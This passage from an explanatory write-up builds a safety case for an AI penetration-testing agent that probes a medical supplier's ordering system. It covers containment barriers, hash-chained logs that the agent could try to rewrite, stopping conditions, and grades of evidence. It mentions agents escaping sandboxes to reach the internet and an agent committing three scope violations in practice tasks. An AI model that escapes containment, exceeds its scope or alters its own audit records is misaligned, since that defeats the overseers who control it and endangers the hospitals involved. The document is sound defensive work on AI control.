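  - Defeater 5.3: restoring the morning's backup would erase the orders that hospitals had placed since then.
  - Answer 5.3: the supplier copies each order to a separate log as it arrives, and the seven-minute rehearsal included putting the orders back.
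  - Defeater 5.4: nobody can restore the privacy of a record that the agent has read.
  - Answer 5.4: Claim 5 doesn't cover disclosure. The harness halts the run at the first real hospital's record, and the supplier decides what to tell the hospital.

If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's authority until the owner has rehearsed successfully again. The seven-minute result leaves only three minutes for somebody to notice the damage and decide to restore. Two separate outages would break the limit, so after any outage that needs a restoration, the agent doesn't return to the live application that week.

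Recovery also depends on records that the agent can't alter. A hash chain's fingerprints expose a change to a single log entry, but dos Santos points out that somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite it with a new, consistent chain. The harness therefore sends the latest fingerprint to the supplier every hour, so a rewritten log won't match the fingerprints the supplier holds.

### The weakest necessary evidence

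The tree now has five claims, each with evidence and at least one answered defeater. Under the rule in *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a reviewer grades the evidence on each point as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The overall claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the points whose failure alone would defeat the argument. If the evidence for containment is weak, a better grade for recovery doesn't raise the overall grade.

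| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission | Strong | Signed documents, ownership checks and a test of the refusal |
| 2. Containment | Moderate | Many escape attempts, but the firm ran them itself |
| 3. Supervision | Moderate | Only 20 drills, which the testers half expected |
| 4. Behaviour | Weak | Thirty practice tasks, none on a real network |
| 5. Recovery | Moderate | One rehearsal |

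The grades rank the evidence but don't give a probability of safety. Even if every point has a good grade, the points together may not be enough, as the shared address list showed.

Claim 0 is moderate for the staging copy and weak for the live application, because only the live half needs Claim 4. On the staging copy, the firm assumed from the start that the agent would try to leave, and the worst it can do inside is wreck a copy full of invented data. On the live application, Answer 4.4 turns out to be wrong. A tester approves each proof, but the agent wrote it, and a request that looks harmless may overload the database, so the testers are partly trusting the agent to choose a gentle method.

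Singh and colleagues warn against dropping a requirement merely because its grade is inconvenient. The firm instead changes the engagement so that it no longer needs the agent's judgement, by rewriting the live column of the operating limits. The agent may scan the live application at a slow rate set by the harness and report suspected vulnerabilities, but it may not write attacks there. A tester chooses proofs that worked on the staging copy without side effects, and the harness replays exactly those requests on the live application. Because a query that is harmless on a small database can stall a large one, the supplier first fills the staging copy with as many invented records as the live system has.

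The live half then rises to moderate. However, some flaws exist only on the live application, such as a careless setting that nobody copied to staging. The agent may notice signs of one, but a person will have to confirm it by hand, at the client's expense. That expense is reasonable for a system that hospitals use.

Singh and colleagues also discuss a made-up case like this one, in which an agent completes tasks well with practice tools and somebody concludes that it can safely use real accounts. They grade the support for that conclusion as absent, because the practice runs don't show that the permission controls would hold on real accounts. Likewise, the three days on the staging copy provide no evidence about containment on the live application, so that evidence has to come from the morning boundary checks on Thursday and Friday.

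The grades also assume that the evidence is genuine. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which sketches part of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company, includes a claim that the safety case, its review and the final decision all lie outside the agent's permissions. The company must enforce and monitor this. The testing firm's agent drafts the findings for the client, but people write up the escape tests and drills and store the results where the agent has no access.

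### What the approver signs

The approver is the testing firm's technical director, who didn't build the case and isn't paid by results. The supplier's managing director has already signed for permission. The approver signs one page, based on the authorisation record that Raftari proposes:

- the model and harness versions, the two targets, the operating limits, and the agent's tools and credentials
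- the largest number of runs and the most the firm may spend on computing
- the estimated chance that the agent reaches an outsider, about 0.2%, with the assumptions behind it (a 5% common cause and attempts in one run in ten)
- the weakness nobody could fix, which is that the agent may behave differently on a real network
- four named people: the owner of the engagement, the supplier's engineer responsible for the systems, the security lead who may stop the test without asking anyone, and the person who would contact anyone affected

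The approver could reasonably refuse at 0.2%, or ask the firm to measure more before starting, but the page at least shows the risk they would be accepting. Describing the safeguards as "three independent layers of protection" would have implied a risk about 500 times smaller.

### What stops the test

Raftari recommends setting the stopping conditions before a run begins, when nobody is yet attached to finishing it. During a pause, the agent can suggest actions but not take them. A halt ends all runs and cancels the agent's credentials.

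| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The harness refuses an out-of-scope request | Pause while a tester reads the steps that led to it |
| The firewall drops a request that the harness let through | Halt, because one barrier has failed |
| The live application fails three service checks in a row | Halt, and the supplier's engineers take over |
| A real hospital's record appears | Halt, and the firm tells the supplier |
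| The model version changes | Halt |
| The log, the monitor or either stop control fails | Halt |
| A tester doesn't answer an approval request within five minutes | The harness refuses the action and pauses the agent |

In the second row, the firewall let nothing out, but this offers little reassurance. The approver accepted a risk based on three working barriers, and one of them has just failed for a reason nobody yet understands.

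After a halt, the security lead may restart the test only after someone has explained the cause and tried, under supervision, to break the repaired control. Closing the last known hole isn't enough. OpenAI did that in July before resuming its evaluations, and agents reached the internet again within a day or so.

### When the case expires

The signed scope expires at 16:00 on Friday, after which the harness takes no action. The testers then have until 18:00, when the safety case expires, to remove what the agent created. The case expires earlier if a review trigger occurs, such as a new model or a new release of the ordering application. The supplier has agreed not to release any software that week.

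If the supplier wants another test in April, the firm can keep the tree and most of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern for systems that change: the owner shows that it controlled the update and compares the new and old versions on the same safety tests. The firm would repeat the escape attempts, the drills and the 30 practice tasks with April's model, and a worse result on any of them would reopen the branch it supports. The permission branch needs new signatures even if nothing has changed.

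### A version to refuse

By Friday afternoon the agent has found four flaws on the staging copy and none on the live application. The supplier's managing director is pleased and, since the agent is already set up, asks whether it could run over the weekend on the live application, follow the connections into the hospitals' stock systems, and check whether a criminal could get in that way. The agent would work alone and choose its own targets, as agents do at OWASP's L4.

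The approver should refuse, though the question is a good one because a criminal might well try that route. The supplier can't consent on behalf of 60 hospitals, so Claim 1 is false however well the barriers work. The firm would have to open the firewall to the systems it was meant to protect, which removes Claim 2. Nobody would be watching on Saturday night, and the supplier's engineers can't restore a hospital's computers. Only Claim 4 would remain, and its evidence is three violations in 30 practice tasks.

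The firm can offer to attack the simulated stock system on the staging copy, under a new safety case with its own dates. Any hospital that wants its real system tested would have to sign its own rules of engagement.
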